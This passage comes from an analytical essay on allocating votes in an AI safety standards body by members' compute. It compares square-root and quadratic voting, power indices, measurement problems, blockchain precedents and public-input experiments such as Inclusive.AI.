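| D | 4.1% | 2 | 10.5% | 2 | 9.1% |
| E | 4.1% | 2 | 10.5% | 2 | 9.1% |

The square-root rule cuts A's share of the votes by 24 percentage points but leaves its share of power close to its share of compute. The rule still weakens A, which would have all the power if votes were proportional to compute. Under the square-root rule, the other four members can stop A if they all agree. With one vote each, every member would have 20 per cent of the power.

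B has a larger share of the votes than it would under a proportional rule, and twice as many votes as D, but it has no more power than D because its extra votes never change a result.

Kovalchuk and colleagues prove that switching from proportional to square-root votes always reduces the largest holder's share of the votes and raises the smallest holder's, as long as their stakes differ. A member gains share if the square root of its stake is less than the total stake divided by the sum of the square roots of all the stakes. In the example body that threshold is 97/19, or about 5.1, so every member with less than about 26 units of compute gains share, which is everyone but A. They warn that a share of the votes is not the same as power, and B's case shows why a body shouldn't judge the rule by vote shares alone.

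The Shapley–Shubik index gives almost the same answer. If members join a proposal's supporters one at a time, in random order, a member's index is the probability that its arrival completes a majority. A completes the majority when it arrives second, third or fourth out of five, so it has 60 per cent of the power, and the others have 10 per cent each.

The index can also be used to calculate how often each member gets its way. According to Grimmett, if every member votes by coin toss, each is on the winning side with a probability of one half plus half its absolute index. A would win about 94 per cent of the time and each of the others 56 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a member with no power. Real companies don't vote at random, and the index measures only the power that comes from the rule itself, not the effect of some members tending to agree. If B, C, D and E opposed A on every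 limit on capability, A would lose all of those votes, but if E always sided with A, A would never lose.

### When votes are a good guide to power

Members can have votes without having any power. Petróczy recalls that Luxembourg had a vote but no power in the council of the European Communities, the forerunner of the EU, from 1958 to 1972. It had 1 of the 17 votes, and a decision needed 12. The other five members each had an even number of votes, so their votes in favor could never add up to exactly 11, the only case in which Luxembourg's vote would have mattered.

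In large councils the gap between votes and power is usually small. Grimmett calculates it for 27 EU states with square-root weights and a simple majority. Germany, the largest, has 10.0 per cent of the votes and 10.4 per cent of the power, and the smaller states fall short of their share of the votes by no more than about 2.5 per cent of that share. Kovalchuk and colleagues attribute to Penrose the discovery that power grows roughly with the square of a voter's votes, and they connect this with quadratic voting. The formula that he published in 1952 is different. As Lindner and Machover (2003), in *L S Penrose’s limit theorem*, present it, power is simply proportional to votes:

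absolute power ≈ votes × √(2 / (π × sum of all members' squared votes))

Penrose assumed many voters, each with a tiny share of the votes. Lindner and Machover find that the match between votes and power generally holds in bodies with many voters, as long as the largest voter is not too many times the size of the smallest. The example body has only five members, and one of them, A, has 42 per cent of the votes. The formula gives A a probability of 0.65, but the true figure is 0.875. Lindner and Machover's refined version, which leaves A's own votes out of the sum, gives 1.11, which is impossible for a probability.

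A large membership does not solve the problem if one member still has a large share of the votes. Petróczy calculates the power of a voter with 20 per cent of the votes when equal small voters share the rest. By the normalised Banzhaf index, the large voter has 48 per cent of the power against 50 small voters, 74 per cent against 100, and 99.9 per cent against 300. When small voters decide independently, their votes mostly cancel out. With 100 of them, the net vote is typically about 8 per cent of the total, well below the large voter's 20 per cent.

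The Shapley–Shubik index gives the same voter about 25 per cent throughout, so the choice of index matters much more here than in the example body. Petróczy prefers the Banzhaf index for such cases, citing Dennis Leech's finding that the Shapley–Shubik index tends to understate the largest member's real influence. The difference would matter to a body like the 120-member Open Secure AI Alliance if it ever gave one large developer a fifth of the votes.

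The number of votes needed for a decision also affects power. For the 191 members of the International Monetary Fund, Petróczy finds that shares of power are closest to shares of votes when a decision needs 58 or 59 per cent of the votes. In the example body, requiring 11 of the 19 votes, or 58 per cent, cuts A's share of power from 64 to 50 per cent. A can no longer win with only D or only E, so B and C each become twice as powerful as D or E. Requiring 12 votes would give A a veto, because the other four have only 11.

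### The point at which one member regains control

Under square-root weighting, a member that grows large enough can again decide everything alone. How large it has to be is easiest to see when the others are all the same size. Suppose that the leader has a stake of L and faces n members with a stake of s each. The leader has √L votes and the others have n√s between them, so the leader has a majority by itself if

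√L > n√s, or L > n²s = n × (ns)

The others' combined stake is ns, so the leader needs more than n times that amount to outvote them. Under proportional voting, it needs only more stake than the others combined. In a body with three members, like the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a leader facing two equal partners would need more than twice their combined compute, or more than two thirds of the total. With five members it would need more than four fifths, and with 120 members more than 99 per cent.

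Equal opponents are the hardest for a leader to overcome. When their stakes differ, the condition is

L > (√s_1 + √s_2 + … + √s_n)²

For a given combined stake, the right-hand side is largest when all the stakes are equal. For example, two opponents with 16 units each can stop a leader with up to 64 units from controlling the body. If one has 31 units and the other has 1, their combined stake is still 32, but a leader with 44 units has control.

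In the example body, the other four members have 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 11 votes, so A takes control when it has more than 121 units of compute, about 3.7 times the others' combined stake of 33. A now has 64 units, so it would have to almost double its compute while the others added none, which is plausible given how fast developers add compute. A could also take control without adding any compute by splitting into four members with 16 units each, which would have 16 votes in total.

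Between those sizes, A's power rises in steps. Once A has more than 49 units, it can win with any one partner, because its votes, now just over 7, and D's 2 together exceed the 9 held by B, C and E. Every member's power then stays the same until A reaches 121 units, which is more than double the compute it had at the first step. A small increase beyond that would leave the others with no power.

Quadratic pricing has the same limit when there is only one issue. With more than 121 credits, A can win any single issue by spending everything on it. If two issues share one budget and all members vote at the same time, the other four could put all 11 of their votes on either issue. To be certain of winning both, A would need more than 11 votes on each, which takes more than 242 credits.

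## Compute instead of tokens as the source of votes

The credit budgets in these examples assume that someone can count A's compute and that A gives something up when it votes. Tokens make both easy because a blockchain ledger lists every token and the account that holds it, and software can lock tokens during a vote or take them as payment. Compute consists of machines that one company may own and another rent, and voting doesn't use them up.

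| Property | Tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | A ledger shows every balance | Members report it or outsiders estimate it |
| Holder | One account at a time | Owner and tenant can both claim the same chip |
| Locking | Software can freeze a balance | An idle chip loses money every hour |
| Spending | Voters can pay with tokens | Voters keep all their chips |
| Lifetime | Unlimited | Chips fail, or newer ones replace them |

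### Votes without a price

Casting votes that come directly from chips uses nothing up, as with a long-standing shareholder's square-root votes, so members cast all their votes on every issue.

Suppose the example body uses square-root weighting to decide whether to accredit an auditor. B, C and D need the auditor, and accreditation is worth 5 credits to each of them. A and E slightly prefer another firm and would lose 1 credit each. The motion fails by 10 votes to 9, although its supporters would gain 15 credits in total and its opponents would lose only 2. This happens because each member's votes depend on its compute, not on how much it cares about the decision.

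A body can turn each member's compute into a single budget of credits for the whole year's decisions, so that voting on one decision again leaves fewer credits for the others. A would then have to consider whether a slight preference between auditors was worth spending 25 of its 64 credits on five votes.

The body could also require members to contribute computing time for votes, which they do use up, and spend that time on shared safety tests. Suppose one vote required 10,000 hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, so that ten votes required a million hours. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimates OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 as equivalent to about 1.74 million H100s. Using all its capacity, OpenAI could supply the hours for ten votes in about 35 minutes. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, formerly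 called xAI, had the equivalent of about 615,000 H100s and would need over an hour and a half. The requirement would have to be far higher to make either developer hesitate, and it would always take a larger share of the smaller developer's capacity.

### What to count

Both schemes need an agreed measure of compute. A body could count the chips a member owns, the chips it uses, the operations it performs in training, or the money it spends.

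Owned chips are the easiest to trace because there are records of their sale. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies mainly on the revenue that chip makers report, but chip makers may book a sale months before the chips start running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which only 12 to 16 million were running. A member could therefore gain votes from chips it hadn't yet installed. Some data centres also have several owners, so the body would need a rule for dividing the chips among them.

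The number of chips in use is a better guide to what a developer can do, but outsiders usually have to infer it. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of its computing capacity, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into chip counts by assuming that OpenAI's purchases follow the mix of chips Nvidia sold each year (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). It also allows for a small chance that the power figures include cooling and other overheads. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's spending gives 1.64 million H100 equivalents, close to the 1.74 million from the power figures.

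The evidence for other developers is weaker. The figure for Anthropic rests mainly on a leaked OpenAI memo, so a body that used it would base one member's votes on a competitor's estimate. Google and Meta also run advertising and recommendation systems on their chips, and neither publishes how many its AI laboratory uses. Epoch AI puts Google DeepMind's share of Google's running chips at between one third and two thirds, and acknowledges "significant guesswork".

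This lets parent companies gain votes easily by reclassifying chips without moving them. Google had about 3.42 million H100 equivalents running at the end of 2025, of which DeepMind used perhaps 1.58 million. If Google persuaded the body to count all 3.42 million, its stake would be 2.2 times as large and its square-root votes would rise by almost half.

An auditor could check claims against electricity meters, cloud invoices and records of which jobs ran on which chips. Developers would be reluctant to show these to one another. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic already warns in its share prospectus that cloud suppliers could learn about its business from its computing needs and use that knowledge to compete with it. The auditor would have to keep the records confidential and publish only each developer's number of votes.

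Training operations are closer to what a safety body wants to control. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) argues that developers know how much compute went into each model and could publish it at once. However, a count of final training runs would miss most of a developer's compute. Epoch AI reports that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to running models for users, and that in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final runs. The measure would also penalise efficiency, since a developer that trained an equally good model with half the operations would lose votes. A developer short of votes could gain them by training a model for longer than it needed.

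Auditors routinely check spending, but developers pay such different prices for computing power that spending is not a fair measure of it. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind may pay less than half as much for the same computing power as a company that rents Nvidia chips, because Google designs its own chips and does not charge itself a profit margin. If votes were based on spending, DeepMind would get fewer votes for the same computing power. Members could also inflate their bills. For example, a supplier that had invested in a developer could overcharge it for computing and return the money as further investment.

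The choice of measure makes a large difference even between two companies that rent their chips. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for 2025. The last column shows how many votes Anthropic would have for every 100 of OpenAI's under square-root weighting.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic relative to OpenAI | Votes per 100 of OpenAI's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spending on cloud computing | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion | 42% | 65 |
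| H100 equivalents, year end | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 68% | 83 |
| Electrical power, year end | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW | 74% | 86 |

The square root narrows the differences between measures and reduces the reward for exaggeration in the same way. A member that overstates its compute by 21 per cent gets 10 per cent more votes.

Each member's votes would also depend on the unit used to measure compute. An H100 equivalent rates each chip by its maximum number of 8-bit operations per second, so Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. Chips with the same rating may differ in how well they run AI agents. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. A member whose chips were well suited to agents would want the body to adopt a different unit, and the members would probably have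 to vote on which unit to use.

### Vote shares by compute used

Epoch AI estimates how much compute five large American developers used at the end of 2025, including rented compute. The table converts the central estimates into shares of the votes.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Proportional votes | Square-root votes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 24.2% |
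| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 23.1% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 20.0% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 18.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 14.4% |

These developers are much closer to each other in size than the example body's members are. Their Herfindahl index is 0.22, just above the 0.20 that five equal members would have, compared with 0.47 for the example body.

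With proportional votes, OpenAI and DeepMind together have a majority. By the normalised Banzhaf index, each has 28.6 per cent of the power and the other three developers have 14.3 per cent each. With square-root votes, any three developers have a majority but no two do, so each of the five has exactly 20 per cent of the power. For decisions by simple majority, the body could get the same result by giving each developer one vote, without measuring compute.

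That result is fairly robust to errors in DeepMind's figure, which is the least certain. If the other four estimates are right, the five stay equal under square-root weighting unless DeepMind has more than about 2.41 million equivalents, which is near the top of its range. Proportional voting is more sensitive to that figure. Near the bottom of DeepMind's range, OpenAI could form a majority with Anthropic but not with DeepMind. Near the top, DeepMind could form a majority with either OpenAI or Anthropic.

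In the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, using square-root instead of proportional votes would not change which founders could form a simple majority. OpenAI, one of the three founders, would have 38.6 per cent of the votes under the proportional rule and 36.0 per cent under the square-root rule, and under either rule any two founders could outvote the third.

### Who votes for rented chips

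The shares are very different if votes follow chip ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Anthropic's main suppliers in 2025 were Amazon and Google, and it has since added others. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned about a quarter, and Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent.

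If the five developers' votes depended on the chips that they or their parent companies owned, OpenAI and Anthropic would have almost no votes. Google owned about 5.0 million H100 equivalents, Meta about 2.3 million, and SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, roughly 0.6 million. If votes were proportional to chips, Google would have 63 per cent and control every decision. With square-root votes, it would have 49.4 per cent, and Meta and SpaceX could narrowly outvote it together.

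A small error in the chip estimates would reverse that last result. Google would gain control with more than about 5.25 million equivalents, and Epoch AI's range for Google's chips is 4.25 to 5.85 million. The body could not tell from such estimates whether it had a dominant member.

Counting compute by use is better than counting it by ownership, because the main purpose of a standards body is to govern what developers build, and a developer that rents chips decides what to train on them and when to release it. If owners had the votes, Oracle would help decide how OpenAI tests its models while OpenAI had almost no say. The argument for counting owners is that they control the machines and could cut off a developer that broke the rules. If votes follow use, suppliers can still help by confirming how much they rent to each member. The body must apply the same rule to everyone, because if it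 counted Google's chips by ownership and Anthropic's by use, the chips that Anthropic rents from Google would count twice.

If votes depend on how much compute each developer uses, a company that leases out computing capacity also gives up some of its influence over AI standards. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents. Applied to the figures for the end of 2025, this contract would raise Anthropic's share of square-root votes from 20.0 to 22.8 per cent and cut SpaceXAI's from 14.4 to 10.5 per cent.

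Basing votes on compute also gives suppliers influence over their customers' votes. Forlini reports that Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its suppliers, competitors and investors, and warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". A supplier could reduce a rival's votes by refusing to renew its lease. Whether an investor and the developer it finances should count as one voter is a separate question of common control.

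Some compute has no obvious single user. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers for its own customers, and Amazon and Google do the same with Anthropic's. Anthropic pays for this compute and books all the revenue. OpenAI did not pay for the compute Microsoft used and, before 2026, booked only a fifth of the revenue. Epoch AI follows the companies' accounts, so it counts this compute for Anthropic but not for OpenAI. It estimates that this choice changes a developer's total by 10 to 25 per cent. If OpenAI's total were 25 per cent higher, it would get 12 per cent more votes under the square-root rule.

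A body that allocates votes by compute should count a lease only when the chips start running. If it counted signed contracts, it would give votes for chips that nobody had yet installed. According to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had also signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet begun.

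### What growth does to the votes

Token holdings can stay the same for years, but compute changes so quickly that vote shares based on it can be out of date within months. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic will spend almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, more than the $6.8 billion it reportedly spent on cloud computing in all of 2025.

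Suppose that A's compute grows from 64 to 640 units while that of the other four members of the example body stays the same. A's square-root votes rise from 8 to about 25, against 11 for the others combined. The square root reduces a tenfold increase in compute to a threefold increase in votes, but A's share of the votes still rises from 42 to 70 per cent, which is enough to decide everything alone. If A's compute quadrupled each year, it would reach 640 units in about 20 months.

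The other members would normally grow too, and then only the difference in growth rates matters. If A's compute quadruples every year while the others' triples, the ratio of A's votes to theirs rises by a factor of √(4/3), or about 1.15, a year. It starts at 8/11, and A takes control when

(8/11) × (4/3)^(t/2) > 1

which happens after about 2.2 years. Epoch AI uses the same two growth rates to illustrate how OpenAI and Anthropic together could outgrow the rest of the industry. The square root therefore delays the dominance of a member that keeps growing faster than the others, but it doesn't prevent it.

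A member also loses votes if it holds back while the others grow. Suppose one of five equal members stops adding compute for a year because it thinks the next models would be unsafe, while the other four increase theirs 3.3 times. Its share of the votes falls from 20 to 7 per cent if votes are proportional to compute, or to 12 per cent under the square-root rule. The most cautious member would lose influence just when the body might be considering a slowdown of the kind Hassabis proposed. The body could avoid this by freezing every member's stake as soon as anyone formally proposed a slowdown, though the vote shares would then gradually go out of date.

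### Building for votes

If votes depend on compute, members may build more of it to gain influence. Square-root weighting weakens this incentive most for the largest members. A needs 17 more units of compute to go from 8 votes to 9, while D needs 5 to go from 2 to 3. Under proportional voting, each would need one more unit for one more vote.

The cost of a chip, however, is a weak price on votes, because the chip brings votes on every issue for as long as it runs and its owner can also earn money with it. According to Forlini, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion in revenue. A developer that builds compute capacity for commercial reasons gets the votes at no extra cost.

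Building compute only to gain votes would be expensive. To get 10 per cent more square-root votes on the end-2025 figures, Anthropic would have needed another 250,000 H100 equivalents. At Epoch AI's estimate of about $1.34 an hour each for long rentals in 2025, they would have cost about $2.9 billion a year. In the body of five developers, the extra votes would have given Anthropic no more power, because any three members, and no fewer, would still have made a majority.

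The incentive is strong only when a small increase crosses a threshold. If votes followed ownership, Google, with 5.0 million equivalents, would need the same 250,000 more to gain sole control, and it would probably add that many anyway. Members close to such a threshold would have a reason to build faster, and the others would have a reason to build in order to stop them, neither of which a safety body should encourage.

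If the body counted chips on a single day, a member could raise its count far more cheaply by renting than by building. Renting 250,000 H100 equivalents for that day would cost about $8 million at the same hourly price, although short rentals cost more and that many chips might not be available. Averaging the count over the year would prevent this, because one day's rental would then add less than 700 equivalents to the member's count.

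### Networks that vote by capacity

Bitcoin has weighted votes by computing power for years. Its miners compete to add blocks of transactions to the ledger, and they can signal support for a rule change by setting a marker in the blocks they produce. Miners pay nothing to signal. A miner with a tenth of the computing power produces about a tenth of the blocks, so votes are proportional to compute.

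In late 2016, Bitcoin miners began signalling support for Segregated Witness, a change to how transactions store signatures. It needed support from 95 per cent of the blocks in a two-week period, and for months it fell far short. The change took effect in August 2017, after some users had threatened to enforce it without the miners' consent. The miners could delay the change with their votes, but users also had power in the network.

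Filecoin, a network that pays its members to store data, has similarly used storage capacity as a source of votes. In a 2022 poll on a proposal to reward longer storage commitments, the network counted storage providers and token holders as separate groups. It did not adopt the proposal.

Gonka is closer to the case of AI developers. It is a blockchain network whose members, called hosts, run AI models on their own chips, and only hosts can vote. In each epoch of about 23 hours, hosts take a computing test and check one another's results. According to Gonka's *Voting on Proposals*, a host that fails has no vote in the next epoch. Votes are proportional to verified compute and hosts spend nothing to cast them, so Gonka uses neither quadratic pricing nor a square root.

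Gonka's main difficulty with compute-based voting was unverified growth. According to its *Announcements*, a host that suddenly claimed more compute used to get more votes at once. An upgrade in October 2026 limited each host's votes to the compute it had confirmed in the previous epoch. New hosts start with no votes, although they earn rewards immediately. The same upgrade allows approved challengers to make a host stop its normal work and prove its full capacity. The challenger puts up a payment, which the host keeps if it passes.

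Gonka also has safeguards besides compute. Gonka's *Proposals* states that, after an initial grace period, hosts get only 20 per cent of their voting weight by default and must lock up coins to use the rest. This restores the main advantage of tokens, since the network can hold coins as security but cannot hold a host's chips. While the network is small, three validators run by the project team also have boosted votes, about a quarter of the total. Gonka's *Voting Power, Genesis Guardians and Delegation* lists preventing a cheap takeover as one reason for the boost.

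The hosts also vote on the exchange rate between different kinds of compute. A host's voting weight depends on which AI model it runs, because each model has its own conversion factor. In May 2026 the hosts approved an upgrade that cut the factor for one model, Kimi K2.6, from 1.26 to 0.78. Hosts running it then got 38 per cent less weight for the same test result. AI developers would face the same conflict of interest if they voted on how many H100s a Google chip is worth.

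Hosts did not always use their free votes. In September 2026 a proposal for a software update and payments to contributors failed with no votes against it, because hosts with only about 6 per cent of the voting weight took part and the rules required 25 per cent. The hosts passed it two days later, after a second appeal for votes. A proposal for the October upgrade also failed at first for lack of turnout, again with no votes against.

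Gonka's test could work for large developers, but an hour at full capacity would take about $2.3 million of OpenAI's computing time at the 2025 rental price and interrupt a service with around a billion users. The test would prove that OpenAI could use the chips at that moment, but not who owned them or how long OpenAI would keep them. That is enough for a body that bases votes on the computing power a developer uses, provided that it tests without notice and more than once a year.

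## Whether more compute should bring more votes

Even an accurate count of each member's compute would not settle whether compute should carry votes. The usual argument that quadratic voting is fair assumes that influence should follow how much a decision matters to the voter, that spending shows how much it matters, and that voters have comparable budgets. Allocating credits by compute conflicts with the third assumption, and there are reasons to doubt the other two when the voters are AI developers.

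### Concern, spending and budgets

Posner and Weyl's *Voting Squared* (2015), which proposes quadratic voting for elections, argues that the trouble with majority rule is that majorities win even when the minority has more to lose. For example, people with asthma would give up a great deal for cleaner air, while most other people would give up only a little. If each person has one vote, the larger group gets its way however little it cares.

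A body cannot find out who cares most just by asking, since voters can exaggerate. Posner and Weyl see little use in surveys that ask people what a public good is worth to them, because nothing rewards an honest answer. Making voters spend credits to vote discourages exaggeration, provided that they have some other use for the credits. Even then, spending shows the strength of a preference only if giving up a credit is about equally hard for every voter.

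### The objection from wealth

When votes cost money, this last condition fails. Posner and Weyl accept that the rich will pay more than the poor for the same non-financial benefit, because money is worth less to the rich, but they offer several replies.

Under quadratic voting, the rich could not simply vote to take money from the poor. Suppose a proposal takes $1 from everyone in the poorer half of the population and gives $50 to everyone in the richest 1 per cent. Each rich person would spend at most $49, which buys seven votes. There are 50 poorer people for each rich one, and they can each buy half a vote for 25 cents and win by 25 votes to seven.

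Posner and Weyl also argue that rich people are often on both sides of an issue, and that one person would have to spend more than $1 million to outvote a thousand people who spend $1 each. The money goes back to the voters, so those who get their way in effect pay the others. The argument that rich people are on both sides is the weakest, and the article itself cites evidence that the wealthiest Americans tend to agree with one another. In a body with one dominant member, all of that member's wealth is on the same side of any issue.

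For anyone who still objects that wealth would influence the vote, Posner and Weyl suggest giving all voters equal sums of an artificial currency. This has become the standard reply, and Georgescu and colleagues describe its aim as eliminating that influence.

That reply doesn't work when credits are set by compute. Suppose a reporting rule would save A $4 million and cost D and E $3 million each, while B and C are indifferent. If members pay for votes with money, and A, D and E all expect a vote to matter equally, they cast votes in proportion to those sums and the reporting rule is defeated 6 to 4. Now suppose they use credits instead, and each of the three has one other issue that matters to it just as much, so it spends half its credits on each.

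| Credits | A's votes for | D's and E's votes against | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 16 for each member | 2.8 | 5.7 | Rejected |
| One per unit of compute | 5.7 | 2.8 | Adopted |

When compute sets the credits, A can take money from smaller members even though they lose more than it gains. A rich voter would compensate them under the money version, but A does not, because its votes cost it no money. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work that combines blockchains with AI, calls votes in proportion to tokens "inherently plutocratic" because concentrated wealth brings concentrated power. Taking the square root of compute reduces that effect, but votes still depend on compute.

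### What the largest developers stand to lose

The best argument for compute-based votes is that compute can measure how much a member loses from a decision. Suppose a safety rule makes every member leave a tenth of its chips idle. A gives up 6.4 units, and the other four give up 3.3 units combined. If influence should be proportional to how much a decision matters to each member, A has a claim to about two thirds of the influence. Compute-based credits would reflect this difference, unlike equal credits.

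However, this argument supports votes in proportion to compute, not to its square root, and proportional votes would let A decide everything alone. The argument also depends on the kind of rule. If a set of safety tests takes one unit of compute from each of the five members, whatever their size, the same reasoning supports equal votes. That unit is 1.6 per cent of A's compute and 25 per cent of D's, so D may well find the rule harder to bear. A single budget for the whole year cannot match both kinds of rule.

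Large developers can also leave. If A left the example body, the members' rules would cover only 34 per cent of the compute they cover now, compared with 96 per cent if D left. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have only voluntary standards. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of the leading AI companies signed in September 2026, as voluntary too. A founder that expected to lose every important vote would have little reason to stay.

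This is a good reason to give A some protection, but not to tie its votes to its compute. The threat to leave already gives A influence, since the other members will soften a rule to keep it in, and extra votes would reward its size a second time. If A needs enough votes to defeat every rule it dislikes, its membership adds little, because it will follow only the rules it would have accepted anyway. Compute also doesn't measure how much A will put up with, which depends on what it gains from belonging, such as other members' incident reports.

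### Compute as a measure of danger

A developer with more compute can usually train more capable models and run more copies of them. Its compute may therefore be a rough measure of both how much a rule would burden it and how much harm it could cause. Compute-based votes thus give a member more say over safety rules as the need to restrain it grows, whereas a body that limits pollution would not normally give a power station more votes for each extra chimney.

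Both arguments start from A's size but reach opposite conclusions. A safety rule burdens A the most, and A is also the member for which the rule is most needed. Quadratic voting cannot determine which of these facts should count for more, because it adds up only voters' gains and losses.

Both arguments also assume that members do similar things with their chips.

**A small lab with a dangerous model.** Suppose D, with 4 units of compute, builds a model that is unusually good at attacking computer systems. The body votes on whether to make D withhold it. D's business depends on the model, so D spends all its credits. The other four labs care moderately and spend 4 per cent of theirs.

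If everyone gets 16 credits, D casts 4 votes against the others' combined 3.2 and blocks the rule. If credits are based on compute, D casts only 2 votes against their combined 3.4, and the rule passes.

Compute-based credits give a better result here, but only by luck. D's compute reflects neither the danger its model poses nor how much D would lose under the rule, and if A had built the same model, A could have blocked the rule easily. The example counts more heavily against the premise that influence should follow concern. D cares most because it profits from a risk that others bear, which is a poor reason to give it more influence. With one vote per member, D would have lost four to one.

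Suppose B has no frontier model and uses its 16 units of compute for advertising and weather forecasts. A limit on the most capable models would not restrict B's work, B creates none of the danger, and the body would still cover every frontier developer if B left. Yet B has twice as many square-root votes as D. If A opposes the limit with 8 votes and C, D and E support it with 7 between them, B's 4 votes decide the outcome.

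If members buy votes with credits and the others spend their whole budgets, B has to spend more than one of its 16 credits to get the limit adopted. That may slightly discourage B from interfering. The body could count only the compute used for frontier models, but it would have to check what each chip was used for.

A safety institute that tests the members' models but has no compute might understand the models' dangers better than anyone else in the body. Under a compute-based rule, it would get no credits and therefore no votes. The arguments from cost and from the threat to leave don't support giving it votes either, because the rules cost it nothing and its departure would not reduce the compute the rules cover.

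Blockchain networks also have to decide how much voting weight to give people who write software or find faults but hold few tokens. *SoK* (2022), a survey of blockchain governance, argues that voting weight should take account of every form of contribution, including work, but deliberately leaves open how much each should count. An AI standards body that followed this advice would have to decide how many units of compute a discovered flaw was worth, and a generous figure would reduce the influence of members with large stakes. The body could avoid this conversion by reserving seats for independent members.

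### People who are affected but have no credits

The institute could become a member, but most of the people whom AI affects could not. Suppose the example body's members would value their losses from a limit on capability at 0.1 credits per unit of compute, or 9.7 in total, while people outside the body would value the harm it spares them at 48.5 on the same scale. If the members gain nothing from the limit, all five oppose it, and it fails under equal votes, proportional votes, square-root weighting and quadratic pricing.

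Posner and Weyl acknowledge a version of this problem. They write that quadratic voting would have been useless against the racial segregation laws of the American South, because the states that passed them kept black citizens from voting.

Austin makes this complaint about the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which the laboratories would fund and no public agency would oversee. Austin quotes Sam Altman's view that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits, and objects that nobody elected him to make that choice. The article also cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Respondents gave up nothing by answering, so by the reasoning behind quadratic voting, the poll shows how many people want such standards but not how much they would give up for them.

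### Experiments on the Inclusive.AI platform

The research project Inclusive.AI has given members of the public credits to spend on decisions about AI. On its online platform, people discuss how a model should behave, first with a chatbot and then with one another, before voting on changes to it. OpenAI supported the project through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme.

In *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues assigned participants at random to one of four groups. Two groups used quadratic voting, and two used weighted voting, in which votes rise in proportion to the tokens spent. Under each method, one group's members all held the same number of tokens, while in the other group a fifth of the members, called "early adopters", held 80 per cent of the tokens.

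With this 20/80 split, each large holder has 16 times as many tokens as each small holder, the same ratio as between A and D. If everyone puts all their tokens on one option, the large holders cast 80 per cent of the votes under weighted voting and 50 per cent under quadratic voting.

In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2025) tested the design on 114 Americans who used generative AI. Participants watched a language model interpret a clip from a 2020 presidential debate and had 48 hours to vote on four options: keeping the model as it was, providing more specific facts, adding a way for users to give feedback, or analysing the speakers' emotions. Afterwards they rated the process on five-point scales, some taken from V-Dem, a project that measures the quality of democracies.

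| Group | Participants | Average rating of the voting process | Average share of tokens for "more facts" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 29 | 3.89 | 43% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 30 | 4.17 | 33% |
| Weighted, equal tokens | 27 | 3.96 | 39% |
| Weighted, 20/80 | 28 | 3.93 | 40% |

By this measure, "more specific facts" was the most popular option in every group. Quadratic voting with unequal tokens received the highest average rating, although the differences are small for groups of about 30.

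Results differed on a narrower question, whether participants thought the distribution of voting power would avoid unexpected outcomes. Quadratic voting raised their confidence that it would by 0.48 points, and equal tokens raised it by 0.40. Combining the two added much more than their separate effects would predict. The published coefficients imply that quadratic voting raised confidence by about one point when tokens were equal and hardly at all when they were not. The square-root rule therefore may not make a body's members comfortable with unequal budgets. Equal tokens also raised ratings of political equality by 0.81 points.

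Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making*, report a similar experiment with 177 people. They recruited 102 participants from countries such as Bangladesh, India and Nigeria for the first round, and 75 blind people in the United States for the second. The participants discussed a DALL·E image of a nurse helping a chief executive, then voted on how OpenAI's model should handle stereotypes.

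In the first round, the share of tokens that people put on using additional information about the user was about 11 percentage points lower under quadratic voting. If the voting method had no effect, a difference in token choices as large as the one observed would arise about 2 per cent of the time. The second round showed no clear effect of the voting method.

The 20/80 split had no significant effect on its own in either round. The test compared how individuals divided their tokens, so it does not rule out an effect on decisions. If large holders want something different from the rest, their extra tokens can change the result even when nobody divides their tokens differently.

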